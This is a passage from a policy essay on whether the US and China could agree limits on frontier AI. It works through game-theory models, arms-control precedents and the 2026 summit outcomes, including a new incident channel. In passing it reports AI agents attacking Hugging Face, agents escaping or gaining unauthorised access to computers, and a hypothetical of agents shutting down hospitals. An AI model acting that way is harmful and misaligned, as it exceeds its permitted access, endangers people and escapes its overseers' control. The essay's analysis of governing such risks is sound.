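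No developer is known to have paused training because a competitor paused. Other developers have copied, or arrived at separately, less demanding measures: outside evaluators, a short delay before release such as Z.ai's, and access for selected defenders. Awareness has affected when developers release some models, who can use them first, and what developers teach the models. Each of those changes can help defenders prepare, even if it lasts only a few weeks.

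Developers' restraint has not limited who may build a frontier model. A new company needs money, chips and staff, but it does not need permission. In the ten-developer example, suppose that growing awareness leads nine developers to halve their yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, while a reckless tenth stays at 5%. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years falls from 76% to 62%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the remaining risk comes from the tenth developer.

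## Whether the United States and China will accept limits

Unlike a company, a government can make competing developers slow down. A limit that the United States and China both enforced would cover most frontier development. Each government has to weigh restraint against the chance of winning the AI race, and its choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

### Two games

Suppose each government can either restrain its developers or let them race. The table gives invented values for one government, depending on whether it expects to control the AI it would build by racing.

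| What the government does | Value to it if the other restrains | Value to it if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains its developers | 4 | 0 |
| Races, expecting to control the result | 5 | 1 |
| Races, fearing that it will lose control | 3 | 1 |

A government that expects to control the result does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. If both governments think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 1 although each could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, since a government that was certain the other would hold back would still race.

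A government that fears losing control of AI is in an assurance game, where restraint is the better choice if it trusts the other side enough. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to it, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is at least as good once *p* reaches 50%. More generally, if racing alone is worth *r*, and *r* is less than 4, restraint is better when *p* is above 1/(5 − *r*). That threshold is 33% when *r* is 2 and 67% when *r* is 3.5. If *r* is 4 or more, no amount of trust makes restraint better.

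Belief in a shared danger can therefore turn the first game into the second, but only if both governments hold it. Suppose China fears losing control and the United States does not. The United States will race, because racing gives it more whatever China does. China can work this out and will race too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Two governments that both fear losing control may still race if neither knows that the other is afraid.

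Inspections can give both governments a reason to hold back even if neither fears AI. Suppose each values racing alone at 5, mutual restraint at 4, both racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If each has a 50% chance of catching the other early enough to join the race, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3 on average, and restraint against a racing rival is worth 0.5. Each government then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than one third likely to do the same. If the chance of detection is 30%, it has to be about 78% sure, and if the chance is below 25%, racing is always better.

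In practice, one government is ahead and more likely to win, so it probably puts a higher value on racing while the other holds back. But the two governments choose more than once, which makes limits easier to accept, because each can start with a small restriction and extend it if the other follows.

### What each government believes

American officials have mostly described the first game. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and a leading negotiator with China, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks on AI governance, because they saw "a winner-takes-all race".

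Chinese officials may see several AI races rather than one. Scott Kennedy of the same think tank said they do, and that they care more about spreading AI through factories and other industries than about building a superintelligence first. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials found loss of control over AI "a bit abstract".

Those two beliefs have opposite effects on a government's willingness to accept limits. A government that doesn't expect AI to give any country a decisive advantage has less to gain by racing alone, so it is easier to persuade to hold back. But if it also doesn't fear losing control of AI, it has little reason to accept inspectors and restrictions.

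Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under Biden, doubts that China is as uninterested as it claims. He told the newspaper that many Chinese engineers admired Anthropic's Mythos model "to the point of despair", and that leaders of Chinese labs complain that they have too little computing power. If he is right, China's apparent restraint is mostly due to a shortage of chips and may end once it has enough of them.

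*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, describes two more obstacles. The United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them itself, and China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its confidential model weights and training methods.

The second obstacle, China's worry about secrets, looks more serious than the first. Washington would gain from a treaty because it could slow down a laboratory in Beijing, which American law cannot do. China's worry is harder to answer because inspection equipment that reveals only a pass or a fail still needs development, and China would have to trust whoever built it.

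### Whether coordination is easier than it looks

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that an agreement is nearly impossible. Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei all say AI is a huge risk while apparently giving in to the arms race. She notes that they are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them was a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She asks whether, if they jointly decided they wanted a mutual pause, they would really be unable to persuade the other people they needed or work out how to verify the pause.

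She takes the same approach to China's leader. She considers whether none of the four has his phone number, he won't talk to them, he is beyond reason, or they have nothing he wants. She evidently finds none of these explanations convincing and thinks the four could try harder.

Grace's argument is strong if the players are in an assurance game. They would then only need to convince one another that they would hold back, and people with that much influence could do a lot to make that happen. In a prisoner's dilemma, a phone call would achieve nothing, because each side would break its promise. Grace takes the four men's warnings at face value, but a person can fear AI and still think a rival's victory would be worse. Amodei wanted to deny China chips so that democracies would stay ahead, which is a different goal from a mutual pause.

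Wilkinson and colleagues, writing a month before Grace, blame the structure of the competition more than a lack of effort. Governments want growth and military advantage, international bodies have no power to enforce rules, and even allies disagree about basic facts. On this view, four determined executives would soon have to deal with people whose interests they could not change.

Events since April support both sides. Altman and, in part, Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down, but American officials responded coldly when AI companies asked for permission to slow down together. The executives evidently can't get everyone's cooperation just by asking. But publishing an essay and requesting an exemption from competition law are modest uses of their influence, so Grace's complaint about effort still has some merit.

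### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. Xi Jinping seemed serious there about an emergency channel. The follow-up in Geneva in 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon changed the subject to export controls. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

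In November 2024 the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest. The change of president interrupted the talks for more than a year. The two governments explored reviving them only after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 alarmed both.

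Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. An analysis from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* gave a less favorable assessment because the new board for managing trade appeared to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

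Suspicion persisted over the summer. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that the talks are about systems far more capable than people.

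Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" and jointly prevent its misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, and the US government tightened its chip controls six days later.

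Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Trump's two remarks are compatible if he wants each country to choose its own guardrails, which would not be a common limit.

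Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

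Trump expects Xi to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper AiF. Trade may take up most of their time. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that they have yet to complete their planned tariff cuts.

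### Agreed, announced and operating

A summit announcement can describe an agreement, a plan or something that officials already do. The table separates them as of early December 2026.

| Measure | How far it has got | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI out of nuclear command | Agreed in November 2024 | Any known way to check |
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in September, with a session due by November | A published result |
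| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, not known to be working | A definition of an incident |
| Sharing of testing methods | Announced by Bessent as an expectation | A known exchange |
| People in major military decisions | Announced by Bessent, in no written statement from the talks | Definitions and monitoring |
| Military crisis communication | Operating | Any known role in limiting AI |
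| Limits on training or releasing models | Not agreed | Everything |

The military talks are an example of an operating channel, with dates, members and a subject to report on. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review how both sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

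The understanding about military decisions has none of these. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. Even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to speed up its decisions, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on it.

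Chris McGuire, who helped make US policy on China and technology, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both countries a reason to keep going.

American policy could still change. After the November midterm elections, in which Trump's party lost ground, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One member's support is far short of the majority needed to pass such a law, and a formal treaty would need two thirds of the Senate. A president can make a simpler agreement alone, but the next president can drop it.

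### A channel for accidents

The incident channel is the most practical of the new measures. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

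Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could alert each other to serious AI incidents, each government would have to make its own AI companies report them. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they share it, and appoint technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

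The United States doesn't meet the first requirement, because no federal law obliges developers to report safety incidents. Even with such a law, officials could not share information through the channel before the companies had it. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could not have explained the attack during that time.

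A government that warns the other about an escaped agent also admits a failure and may reveal what its best models can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well both sides protect such information. A government that suspects the other of using its reports to find weaknesses will send fewer.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Both governments would be worse off if a terrorist group got a model that could help it design a virus. Neither falls behind the other by helping to prevent that, so they are much less tempted to cheat than in a race for superintelligence. China's proposed export controls on hacking tools and Xi's calls to prevent misuse suggest that Beijing recognizes this shared interest.

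Open-weight models are the main difficulty, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest ones and gain users abroad as a result. China would therefore give up more than the United States under a joint ban on publishing dangerous models. Chinese officials might ask for access to chips in return, but the US government has so far shown no interest in that trade. Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were already taking part in cyberattacks, but he cited this as a reason for the United States to stay ahead.

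A narrower rule on biology would be easier to agree on. Paying customers use a model's hacking skill to find flaws in their own software, but few need a model that knows how to make a virus more contagious. The two governments could promise to keep that knowledge about viruses out of open-weight models and to screen DNA orders, without settling who leads in AI or letting inspectors into their data centres. This would help with only one danger, though a serious one.

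### The United Nations

The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. Neither can impose a limit. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and generally cannot overrule a sovereign state.

The panel could still help if both governments are frightened but neither knows that the other is. If American and Chinese scientists signed the same assessment of a danger, neither government could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. The effect would be small unless officials in both countries paid attention.

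### Counting missiles

Rivals have limited dangerous technology before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed a successor, New START, in 2010. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and they regularly told each other where their missiles were.

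Neither side had to trust the other much, because each could count the other's weapons. Missiles, submarines and bombers are large, and satellites could monitor them for changes between inspections. Modest cheating would also have gained little. Hiding 50 extra warheads would have added about 3% to a side's total, which would not have let it escape retaliation.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, because satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what it is computing. A single hidden training run could also matter more than 50 hidden warheads. START is therefore a better precedent for counting chips than for limiting what people do with them.

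It also shows that good inspections are not enough to keep a treaty in force. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. At the Shenzhen summit the United States, China and Russia promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no talks on reducing their arsenals.

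China has long refused to join nuclear arms control talks. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000. A country that is behind won't want to freeze arsenals at their current sizes. The same objection would apply to an AI freeze that preserved the American lead.

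A common ceiling below today's best models, such as the one in the draft treaty, would be more attractive to China because it would remove much of the American lead. The United States would have to give up more, so Washington may find this design the hardest to accept. The Los Angeles Times notes that Beijing has won concessions in past negotiations by claiming to be behind, and that Washington now thinks the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

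### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had given up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

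Alibek's mistake fits the assurance game, in which a player who thinks the other side is racing has a reason to race too. Without inspections, such a false belief can last for decades. The convention probably did some good by making biological weapons shameful, and most countries seem to have kept to it, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, where restraint was most needed.

Governments later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. China's objection to showing anyone its model weights is similar. Both objections arise because harmful and legitimate work use nearly the same equipment.

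The presidents' understandings on nuclear command and military AI resemble the convention more than START, because each government would have to take the other's word about software deep inside the other's armed forces. Commanders have their own reasons for wanting people to control nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep people in control may hold without inspection. A promise not to train a more capable model would have much less support inside the government that made it.

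### The ozone treaty

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later tightened it to phase out CFCs, and every member of the United Nations joined. It is probably the most successful agreement of its kind.

Governments faced an unusually easy choice on CFCs. American officials calculated that cutting them would prevent so many skin cancers that the country would gain even if no other country made cuts. In terms of the two games, restraint was better whatever anyone else chose. Some of the chemical industry came to support the rules because companies expected to sell substitutes.

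The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, while poorer members got extra time and money to adapt. The draft AI treaty copies this approach by offering members supervised access to chips and denying chips to outsiders.

Enforcement was easier because CFCs collect in the air, where scientists in any country can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run by measuring the atmosphere.

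Frontier AI has no substitute as close as the one for CFCs. A hospital could use a specialised medical system instead of a general one, but a government that wants the most powerful AI in the world will not accept a safer but weaker one. The ozone treaty therefore suggests that governments will agree first on safeguards that require them to give up little, and last, if at all, on limits to frontier AI.

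### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system. They cite the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. A disaster makes inaction harder to defend and weakens the people who would normally block an agreement.

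The events of 2026 give this some support. The two governments considered new talks after Mythos alarmed them in spring, and they agreed on an incident channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither incident caused a disaster or led to limits. A larger shock might do more, although the timing doesn't prove that the incidents prompted either step.

The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample. Scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, which frightened governments, and they acted without waiting for mass blindness or ruined harvests. Clear evidence of a future danger was enough when acting was cheap. Limits on frontier AI would be expensive, so evidence alone is less likely to be enough.

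A crisis can also produce the wrong agreement. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that required countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. If AI followed the same pattern, governments would first improve the incident channel, and limits on development might take most of the ten years.

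Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis. They cite the divided response to COVID-19 as a warning and observe that crisis agreements work best when they can build on existing institutions and expertise. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving safety institutes the power to act in an emergency, and investing in ways to shut down a dangerous model.

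An invented example shows how much preparation could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a serious but survivable AI crisis, and that one such crisis in three would lead the two governments to accept limits. The chance of limits within ten years would be about 29%. If preparation raised the proportion to two in three, the chance would be about 50%. That is a large gain from some legal and technical work, but it still leaves an even chance of no limits.

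Preparation matters most if nobody knows at first who caused the crisis. Suppose AI agents shut down hospitals in Shanghai, and investigators find that the agents run on an American model. The agents might have escaped from a company, a criminal might have stolen them, or the US government might have sent them. If Beijing assumes the US government sent them, it will conclude that it must race. The two governments will have only hours to prevent that, so they will need a communication channel that already works.
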